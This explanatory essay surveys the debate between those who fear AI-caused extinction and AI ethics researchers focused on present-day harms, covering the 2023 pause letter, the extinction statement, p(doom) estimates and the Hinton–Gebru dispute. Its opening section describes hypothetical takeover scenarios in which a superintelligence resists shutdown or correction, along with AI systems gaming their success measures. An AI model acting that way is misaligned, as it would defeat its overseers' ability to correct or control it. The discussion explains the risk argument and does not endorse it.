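# How people who fear AI extinction are portrayed, and whose concerns shape the debate over AI harms

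## The people, the two communities and the question in dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. Believers, people who think this risk is large enough to be a priority, include prize-winning scientists, staff and heads of AI companies, and campaigners who want the companies to stop. Journalists and internet users often call them doomers, a mostly pejorative label that many believers reject. Many of their critics study present-day harms, the damage that AI systems already do through discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour, pollution and use in war. Since 2023 these critics have argued that talk of extinction draws attention, money and regulation away from these harms. The dispute reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had resigned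 from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

### Existential risk and present-day harms

The best-known existential scenario is a takeover by a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) lay out the reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a powerful system may end up with a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. Staying switched on and controlling more resources would help it reach almost any goal, so it has reason to resist shutdown or correction. If it can also out-plan and out-persuade its makers, it will probably succeed. The system doesn't need to be malicious. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI with the goal of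 making paperclips kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that involves no takeover. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well largely because they need people's work. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and workers spend that money on what they want. If AI did the work more cheaply, firms that replaced staff would outcompete firms that didn't, and household spending power would shrink. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to care what its citizens think, and the companies growing rich from the change could spend money to protect it. Eventually people would struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities, without anyone having chosen that outcome.

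Gradual disempowerment counts as an existential risk only on a wide definition, unless it ends in extinction, which Kulveit and colleagues think plausible. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in including any "unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive". Swoboda and colleagues restrict the term to extinction because most public discussion does, and they point out that some writers on both sides use "catastrophic" and "existential" as if they were synonyms.

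In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) point to harms that AI is already causing. Workers suffer post-traumatic stress disorder while filtering the outputs of generative systems (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), and immigrants face "digital border walls" (surveillance technology at frontiers). Researchers usually distinguish such harms from existential risk by their scope and by whether society can recover from them. Kasirzadeh doubts this distinction, arguing that disinformation, surveillance and economic disruption might each be survivable but together weaken institutions until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. If that is right, some work against present-day harms also addresses existential risk.

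### Two communities and the people outside them

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners organised mainly around catastrophic and existential risk. Alan Turing warned in 1950 that machines might take control, but the modern discussion began online after 2000 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Bostrom gave it academic form. The community grew up among the rationalists, who used blogs and forums such as LessWrong to practise better reasoning, and within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort and that became a major source of funding. Several of the community's best-known figures hold to longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe how a later research agenda, *Concrete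 Problems in AI Safety*, turned the philosophers' worries into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming the measure of its own success.

The AI ethics community focuses mainly on present-day harms, accountability and the power of AI companies. It draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Timnit Gebru, one of its central figures, co-led Google's ethical-AI team and co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Time reports that Gebru lost her job in 2020 after refusing a demand to take her name off the paper; Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. She founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, according to UC Davis School of Law. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper, had also overseen ethical-AI research at Google, and both women's distrust of AI companies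 comes from having worked there.

When an AI system fails, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look for an old inequity that the system has absorbed and spread. The two communities have also quarrelled over which harms matter most. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were. Mitchell, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". The two communities seldom write together. Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one or the other.

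Many people fit neither camp, or both. Kasirzadeh works on the two kinds of risk together. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects superintelligence eventually and thinks many AI risks are real, but regards human extinction as fantasy. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute in 2026, though he explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he was unsure how worried to be. Another group, the accelerationists, fears that AI is moving too slowly. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes one of them, the White House adviser David Sacks, as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks and Gebru both dismiss the extinction story, but accelerationists want less regulation and AI ethics researchers want more.

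### Four groups of believers

It helps to separate believers into four groups with different interests and goals, though press reports often treat them as one.

Independent believers do not work for AI companies. Hinton is one, and he left Google partly so that he could criticise the industry freely. Others are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. In 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, Tsimerman announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety.

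A second group, which included Coxon until he resigned, works for the companies. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, backed Coxon's account in a post and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment is the task of making a system pursue what people intend.

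Some heads of AI companies also voice the fear. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that year calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Gebru criticizes such people most sharply. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she accused Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of marketing their systems as "superintelligent" while lobbying for self-regulation. Coxon made nearly the opposite charge, that many executives tone down their fears for the press. Either charge might be true of a given executive, but Hinton also signed the 2023 statement, and the motives Gebru attributes to Altman don't explain why.

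The fourth group is campaigners who want AI development stopped. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many people who believe AI could cause extinction do not go that far. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked when humanity should build AI that beats the best scientists. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", although there were only about ten of them in the sample. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with safety experts, some said the movement had made a mistake by advocating a pause, and some said it had made a mistake by supporting the leading AI companies.

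News coverage that merges these groups is easy to find. Axios ran Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) with a summary that referred to "Anthropic's warning", though the warning was one employee's personal estimate. Scripps News introduced Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) by saying that "people in the artificial intelligence industry" say AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. Some of them do say so, but a reader could not tell from that line whether this was an official position, a common opinion among engineers or the view of a few people.

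### What a p(doom) figure means

Hubinger's number is an example of p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. These figures vary widely. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, at effectively zero. Hinton has called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford (2026) endorses that caveat in *The problem with P(doom)*.

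Nobody derives these numbers from past cases, since there are none. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that 10% sounds scientific and so lends authority to a wild claim. That warning is fair for anyone who takes the figure for a measurement. But the figure is still informative as a summary of one person's judgement, because we can see from it that Hubinger disagrees with LeCun and disagrees even more with Yampolskiy.

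If Hubinger's figure is not far above 10%, he expects humanity to survive, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% thinks survival nine times as likely. The argument for acting rests on the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Gowers calculates that, with more than eight billion people alive, cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save an expected eight million lives or more. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, do predict doom in the title of their book, but only if somebody builds superintelligence.

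A 10% estimate is very hard to test. Suppose an onlooker thinks a believer who says 10% and a sceptic who says zero are equally likely to be right, and ten years later everyone is still alive. The sceptic expected this with certainty and the believer with probability 0.9, so the onlooker's confidence in the believer should fall from 50% to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. Harford describes a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that gets round this problem by having AI systems forecast smaller AI disasters as well as enormous ones. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Extinction would include the deaths of a billion people, so these forecasters must think extinction is no more likely. Their view is incompatible with Hubinger's estimate, which covers the decade to 2036.

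Deadlines matter for the same reason, and they are easy to misreport. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but soon afterwards gives it as "by 2030", which shortens the deadline from ten years to about four.

### The distraction claim in four parts

Gebru and colleagues called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk reduces the attention, money or regulation given to present-day harms. An essay in the magazine Noema listed regulators, the public and other AI researchers among those whom the fear of extinction might distract. These groups have different things to give, so the claim may be true of only some of them.

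The claim is about cause and effect, so it always involves comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) instead makes a claim about priorities, that other AI risks are as important as extinction and "much more urgent". This could be true even if no one had ever been distracted from those risks.

Press coverage would support the claim if stories about discrimination or surveillance became scarcer whenever extinction was in the news. If both kinds of story became more common at the same time, that would be only weak evidence against it, because the arrival of ChatGPT made editors want more AI stories of every sort, and coverage of present-day harms might have grown even faster without the extinction stories. A useful count therefore needs each topic's share of coverage as well as the number of articles.

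An experiment would give the strongest evidence about public concern. Researchers can show extinction headlines to people chosen at random and then ask how much they worry about biased algorithms or lost jobs. The claim that talk of extinction reduces concern about other harms would gain support if these people worried less than a comparison group, and lose it if they worried as much or more. Search data are weaker evidence, though Swoboda and colleagues cite them to argue that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as fear of extinction spread.

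A large budget for AI safety does not by itself show that the field has taken money from AI ethics. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says doomers have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars. If a donor would otherwise have paid for malaria nets, that donation took nothing from AI ethics. Stronger evidence would be a funder moving grants from ethics to safety, or ethics organisations losing support as safety funding grew. Stable or rising grants to ethics organisations would suggest that safety has not taken their funding.

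Policy is better documented. Supporters of the claim could point to a government that dropped rules on discrimination to deal with catastrophe, or to companies that won voluntary standards where existing law might have made them liable. Gebru made the second complaint in 2026. Laws that cover both kinds of harm would count against the claim. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. They add that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

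They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but concede that some distraction could occur. Their evidence on policy is a handful of American measures and one British summit. This is enough to refute the idea that politicians stopped caring about present-day harms, but too little to show that talk of extinction took no attention away from those harms. One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation whose 2023 open letter Gebru and colleagues attacked.

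### Who holds a belief and whether it is true

Uuk's employer is a reason to read the paper carefully, but it doesn't change what Newsom signed. The same reasoning applies to people who fear AI extinction. Critics have good grounds for calling the AI safety community unrepresentative, though epidemiologists are unrepresentative too, and some of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* complained that the community was too insular. The New World introduced Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, with the claim that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. That may be true, but whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off depends on how such systems work, not on who is asking.

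Marcus defends Coxon against people who called him a Democratic operative without real evidence, but disputes his argument. Marcus objects that even a superintelligent machine that wanted power would still need some way to kill every last human, and says he has never seen a believer explain this convincingly. Coxon's work in AI has no bearing on the strength of this objection. Believers have to answer it by explaining how extinction would happen rather than by citing their credentials.

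Who holds a belief matters when we are asked to take it on trust. Most readers cannot check Hubinger's reasoning, so they need to know what he stands to gain or lose by it, and whether the many people who agree with him reached that view separately. A hundred estimates from readers of the same forums are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. Sceptics deserve the same scrutiny. Field found that the least worried of 111 AI experts were also the least familiar with safety research. But people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject, and only a tenth of those Field approached replied, so the finding doesn't prove, as some will think, that sceptics are less worried because they know less.

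Representation also matters in choosing who decides. Gebru and colleagues wanted the immigrants, content workers, artists and gig workers most affected by AI to "have a say in this conversation". That demand would stand even if Hubinger's probability estimate were exactly right, because society would still have to decide how much harm to living people to accept in order to lower that probability.

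## The open letters of 2023 and who was heard

Gebru and her co-authors made that demand in March 2023, in reply to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked companies to pause work on their largest models. Fortune (2023) counted the institute among the most vocal groups calling for regulation of AI. Geoffrey Hinton then left Google and told reporters that AI might take control away from people. Later in May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about extinction, which hundreds of scientists and executives signed. In nine weeks, a worry that had been mostly limited to specialists became front-page news. Other researchers, many of them women who had been warning about AI for years, asked why their warnings had not received the same attention.

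### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, released two weeks earlier, for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want to ban AI research in general or products already on sale.

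The letter does not contain the word "extinction", though critics treated it as a prophecy of doom. It contains four questions about whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. Propaganda and job losses were ordinary worries in 2023, unlike replacement by nonhuman minds. The policy proposals near the end were mostly ordinary too. They included a regulator for AI, audits, watermarks to identify machine-made media, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

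Most people learned of the letter through coverage that featured Elon Musk. AllSides' *Tech Experts, Including Elon Musk, Call for Pause on AI Development* compared left- and right-leaning outlets and found that their coverage was similar and that almost every headline named Musk. TIME ran Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023). An exception was *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), but it was published by Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

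Musk's funding of the institute gave reporters a better reason to mention him than his fame did. His foundation gave it about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs the institute, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and found it "quite hilarious" that people saw the letter as a ploy to slow down a competitor. But Musk was an awkward figurehead for a letter that warned about propaganda. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter cited, thought it "pretty rich" of him to sign, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it.

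Pranksters added the names of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the president of China, to the list of signatories before the institute began to verify new signatures.

### The reply from the authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

"Stochastic Parrots" was the first source the letter cited as evidence that AI poses "profound risks". Three of the paper's authors publicly attacked the letter. Dori-Hacohen, who had studied how present-day AI could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change, objected on different grounds. She told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to make those dangers worse. Tegmark replied that citing people meant only that those people supported the specific sentence, and that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention.

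Gebru and colleagues published their full reply on 31 March. They accused the institute of ignoring three kinds of harm: the exploitation of workers and theft of data behind AI products, the spread of synthetic media that reproduce old forms of oppression, and the concentration of power. They blamed longtermism for this neglect. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because, they argued, it makes people trust a chatbot's output and blame the machine for harm instead of the company that built it.

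They said people should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media, and companies should document and disclose their training data and model design and answer for what their products put out. They also wanted regulators to protect workers from exploitation. They did not endorse the pause. They wrote that the race to build larger models was not "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", and they wanted to change who decides where AI goes rather than the speed of its development.

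Gebru and colleagues' charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was too strong, since the institute mentioned propaganda and asked for liability. But it described propaganda as something we might let happen, when it was already happening, and it didn't mention data workers, artists or discrimination. The difference in outlook also shows in a footnote where the institute, seeking a precedent for stopping AI, listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had stopped. Gebru and colleagues objected that the harm was not "potential", because eugenics had already hurt people.

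The two sides were closer on policy than their language suggests. Both wanted watermarks, wanted AI companies to bear responsibility for harm, and said that unelected tech leaders should not make the decisions. Gebru and colleagues added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money should not make them either. A legislator could have written a bill from these shared positions. The two sides disagreed about whether a future system might be dangerous in itself, a possibility that Gebru and colleagues dismissed in their reply as imaginary without giving an argument.

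### What the signatories feared

Gebru and colleagues were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed. For their course paper *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, 21 through conversations and the rest through online forms. The participants came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

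Hardly any of these signatories expected a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. These people signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and Baeza-Yates could see from the names at the top that this letter would get it.

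Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority of the people they interviewed did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". Most interviewees brought up job losses. Others feared voice-cloning scams, propaganda, weapons, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, or the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol who had signed the letter, was angry about Kenyan content moderators who were paid a tiny fraction of an ordinary Meta salary, had no psychological support, and had just sued the company over their dismissal. Gebru and colleagues accused the letter of ignoring almost exactly this kind of harm.

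A few did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build systems more powerful than GPT-4. Many others held views in between. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, worried that AI might help someone make poisons that could kill large numbers of people, and that with some systems "you only have one shot at getting something right". Vardi said doomsday "is not upon us" and declined to say whether it was coming, but he was one of three participants who raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

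These interviews are good evidence for the narrow claim that signing the pause letter did not necessarily mean expecting an apocalypse. Struckman and Kupiec found more than a handful of signatories who did not expect one, and a handful would have been enough to support the claim.

The responses are poor evidence about proportions, as the two students acknowledged. They never say how many people made up the "large majority". If it was 30 of the 37 who took part, the share of all 143 people emailed who did not fear an apocalypse could be anywhere from 21%, if everyone who did not take part feared one, to 95%, if none of them did. The 143 were also a small and unusual group of signatories. Struckman and Kupiec put the letter's total at more than 50,000 signatures, while the institute's page now shows 31,810.

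The answers could also understate how much signatories agreed with the letter and how much they feared extinction. Someone who signed with reservations has more to explain than someone who agreed with every word, and may be more likely to answer a student's email. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism, when signatories might have been glad to distance themselves from the letter. The questionnaires asked what made people nervous about AI but didn't ask about extinction, and a person who gives extinction a 5% chance might well answer "jobs".

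MIT News quotes Will Knight's WIRED report on the study, which said that "relatively few were actually worried" about a looming threat to humanity. This statement describes at most 37 people, though a reader could easily take it as a fact about the signatories in general.

Even so, the study complicates the distraction claim. Several participants cared mainly about present-day harms and signed a letter about "digital minds" because they thought the publicity would bring attention to those harms too. This seems to have only half worked. The letter got enormous attention, but the stories were about Musk, and hardly anyone reported what Winfield thought about Kenyan moderators.

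### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety avoided much of this ambiguity in its 22-word statement of 30 May, which said only that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause or propose a law. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the statement was so limited because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that he had not wanted to push a menu of 30 possible interventions.

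In the preamble to its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people found it hard to voice fears about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make it widely known that a growing number of experts shared them. The statement's purpose therefore depended on its signatures, and the center took more care over them than the Future of Life Institute had at first, confirming each one by email or personal contact.

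More than 350 people initially signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also lists professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. No leader from Meta signed. Hinton had not signed the pause letter. Fortune (2023) reports that he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" but insisted that the existential risk was close enough to need hard work "right now".

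The press could describe the people on this list in several ways. The center's own headline was about "Top AI Scientists", the German broadcaster DW ran *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), and Goudarzi wrote of "industry professionals". Each description fits somebody on the list. Readers tend to treat a warning from scientists as expertise, but when it comes from executives, they may wonder why the executives don't stop developing AI, or what they are selling.

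Journalists also disagreed about how their colleagues had handled the story. A media column from CNN (2023) complained that newsrooms had treated the warning as a routine headline, without the terror some of the experts felt. A Fast Company columnist complained that reporters had been credulous, had not found out how the statement came about, and had let signatories deliver "schlocky science fiction" on television while AI ethicists looked on in dismay. Both complaints could be fair, because a newsroom can publish a frightening claim without checking it and then quickly drop the subject.

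Hendrycks also warned of dangers other than extinction. CNN quotes him listing systemic bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weapons as "important risks that need to be addressed", and the press release calls it crucial to deal with the harms that people already feel. But the 22-word statement included none of this, and it circulated more widely than these comments.

Some signatories of the pause letter were lukewarm about it. That seems less likely for the extinction statement, because a single sentence leaves much less to disagree with, though signing it did not commit anyone to a particular p(doom). Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) who appears in the MIT study, shows how worries about the way AI is built and released can fit with worries about extinction. He had signed the pause letter, and in April he told Struckman that he worried about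 badly specified goals and compared AI companies to engineers who let the public test a new kind of bridge. A month later his name was on the extinction statement.

### Hinton's warning and Gebru's

Hinton resigned from Google at the start of May 2023. The New York Times interviewed him and put the story on its front page, and CNN and PBS had him on air within days. Korn, reporting for CNN, quotes him as wanting to "sort of blow the whistle" on machines that might get control over people. For a whistleblower, he was on unusually friendly terms with his former employer. Fortune (2023) reports that Hinton told the Times Google had been a "proper steward" of AI, and he told PBS that he could have spoken freely while he worked there. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* includes thanks to Hinton from Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist.

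Dean had been much less gracious about Gebru's work. Simonite (2021) recounts in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that in late 2020, Gebru responded to Google's demand over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper by offering to remove her name if the company told her who had reviewed it and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was stable. In a separate email to women colleagues, she accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices". The company ended her employment the next day, and Dean told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He complained, among other things, that one section left out recent work on saving energy. Reviewers at an academic conference later accepted the paper.

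Gebru's exit from Google drew wide attention. Within two weeks, over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition in protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Google's chief executive. The main conference on fairness in computing dropped the company as a sponsor, and one academic turned down a $60,000 grant from it. TIME later named Gebru one of its most influential people, with a tribute by Noble, who had become a friend.

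When Hinton left Google, reporters asked him what was wrong with AI. The reaction to Gebru's exit was mostly about her job and how Google treats its critics, though she had wanted to change the technology. MIT Technology Review summed up the debate after she left as one about corporate influence over AI, the lack of diversity in tech, and whether honest ethics research was possible inside a company. That summary left out the dangers of large language models, which were the subject of her paper. Within months, Google announced a bigger role for language models in its search engine.

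The press probably took Hinton more seriously partly because he was a white man. Whittaker, a former Google employee whose argument is the subject of the next part, thinks it is "notable who seems easy to ignore". But the two cases differ in too many other ways to tell how much this mattered. Hinton had won the Turing Award and was already nicknamed "the Godfather of AI". He spoke about extinction, which makes a better headline than biased training data. He also spoke five months after ChatGPT came out, when millions of readers had tried a language model, whereas in 2020 few people outside the field had heard of one. A fairer test would compare people who said the same thing at the same time. It would also help to look at Bengio, another Turing winner who, according to Fortune (2023), had been voicing near-term worries about AI for years. If reporters paid little attention to those worries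 and a lot to his fear of extinction, then the topic mattered as well as the speaker.

Nielsen (2024) reviewed research on AI coverage and concluded that industry sources tend to lead it and that reporters often take their claims at face value. These habits would favour a celebrated Google scientist over a critic with a small institute, whatever their race or sex.

*These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (Rolling Stone India, 2023), reprinted from the American edition, made the fullest case for the women. In the 2010s Joy Buolamwini, then a student, found that face-detection software worked on her only when she put on a white mask. She and Gebru then tested commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The systems were wrong up to 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women and 0.8% of the time for white men. Safiya Noble had searched Google for "Black girls", looking for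 activities for her daughter and nieces, and got racist pornography. Rumman Chowdhury led a team at Twitter that showed the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white women's faces over those of people of colour. The team was disbanded when Musk took over in 2022, a few months before he signed the pause letter.

Harm of the kind these women predicted had already occurred by the time Hinton spoke. The article describes how police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020, and how Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a false face match when she was eight months pregnant.

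But the headline isn't quite right to suggest that the women gave the same warning as Hinton, only earlier. Gebru had written years before that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community". If Google had heeded her, it would have had better-documented data and stronger outside oversight, and perhaps slower releases. Some of that might also have reduced the danger Hinton describes, but she designed her programme for other reasons.

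The article also uses "AI Doomers" for Hinton, Altman, Amodei and the company leaders who met President Biden that July, and accuses the doomers of quietly fighting regulation. Its example is OpenAI's lobbying in Europe. Hinton had no part in that lobbying and had just quit his job at Google.

When CNN's Jake Tapper raised Gebru's case with Hinton, he said her concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. In one sense this is hard to dispute, because a biased hiring tool will not cause human extinction. But it sounded dismissive as an answer to a question about a colleague who had lost her job, and people took it that way. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired soon after Gebru, told the Associated Press that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

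Rolling Stone India gave Hinton a chance to reconsider his ranking. He stood by it, but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He also said he had kept quiet in 2020 because he had never dealt with Gebru at Google, and colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened. The magazine reduced his answer about the ranking to the claim that he cared more about "his hypothetical than the present reality", omitting what he had said about urgency.

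Mitchell's criticism appeared in a news story about Hinton. So did a remark in another outlet, TribLive, that AI's harms are "really not evenly distributed". Hinton's resignation prompted some reporters to call his critics. A few examples can't show whether this made up for the space given to extinction, which would require counting the coverage.

### Whittaker's argument

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the private messaging app Signal, turned the resentment into an argument. At Google she had organised staff against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone footage. She left in 2019. She says Google forced her out, and Google says she chose to go. In a 2023 interview with Slate, which Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, quotes at length, she reasons roughly as follows:

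1. AI already threatens or damages the lives of low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe.
2. It does not yet threaten the most privileged people.
3. Those who talk about existential risk treat a danger as big enough to act on only when it reaches everyone, the most privileged included.
4. They therefore imply that harm to other people does not matter until the privileged share it.
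5. While society waits for the bigger danger, the existing harms continue.

Whittaker concedes that nobody says this out loud. She finds it in the structure of the argument.

It is well established that AI already harms people with little power, and the arrests of Williams and Woodruff alone show it. People who fear extinction also want action now, contrary to the idea that they want to wait. Signatories of the pause letter asked companies to stop immediately, and the extinction statement was meant to prompt action before the danger arrived, since nobody could act afterwards. Hendrycks and Hinton both called for action on existing harms too.

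Whittaker could answer that such words prove little, and that we should look at what people did. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she said she had not seen Hinton at any of the rallies or heard from him when Google pushed people out, and she called his round of interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". In her telling, when Hinton says that Gebru's concerns are not existential, he means "Those aren't existential to me." This has some force as a criticism of Hinton's silence in 2020, but it is weak as a claim about people who fear extinction in general, since Bengio had raised near-term harms for years and Winfield was furious about content moderators when he signed the pause letter.

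The most common reply to Whittaker is that extinction would kill the marginalised as well. This undermines the step from the third claim in her list to the fourth, which assumes that believers single out extinction because its victims include the privileged. Extinction also differs from a wrongful arrest in other ways, above all in the number of deaths and the impossibility of recovery. If believers were indifferent to a danger that would kill everyone except the wealthiest 1%, Whittaker would be right about them. Nothing in their arguments suggests that they would be, because such a danger would still cause nearly all the deaths they want to prevent. Longtermists do think full extinction would be much worse than that disaster, but their reason is the loss of all future generations. One can object to weighing future people so heavily against people alive today, but that is a different objection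 from Whittaker's.

The reply shows that poor people have a stake in preventing extinction, but not that they would rank the dangers as Hinton does. A moderator in Nairobi who watches videos of murder for under two dollars an hour might want her working conditions fixed first, or might be more frightened of superintelligence than Hinton is. No one in the cases described here asked her. Chowdhury argues that believers are mostly white, male and well off, and worry about AI setting off a nuclear weapon because they don't suffer from ordinary injustice. Nobody had counted the signatories by race or income, and there are exceptions. Marian Croak, a Black executive at Google, signed the extinction statement. She had asked to read Gebru's paper before the company suppressed it, and afterwards took charge of its responsible-AI teams. But if Chowdhury is broadly right, that is a good reason to consult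 more people, though not to think extinction is unlikely.

Another reply is that caring about one harm does not mean denying another, which is logically correct. Someone who gives money to cancer research does not imply that malaria is unimportant, and Hinton ranked two dangers without dismissing either. The philosopher Huw Price, who used to direct a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, goes further in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), his response to a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. He takes up a point from Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh that decisions about a technology now can narrow people's later choices. If so, rules for today's systems also help prepare for tomorrow's. Price wants the two groups of researchers to work together.

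Logic does not settle the matter, however, because attention and money are limited. If a minister has one hour for AI and spends it on extinction, people with other complaints lose out, even if nobody denies that those complaints are real. The distraction claim therefore needs evidence about ministers, newspapers and donors, and Whittaker's point about privilege can't replace it. Her own side also had access to the press. Swoboda and colleagues note that popular media sometimes gave criticism of existential risk extensive coverage. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that*, reported on a speech by Whittaker in Berlin for Fortune, though he treated her view as another extreme position, like that of the believers.

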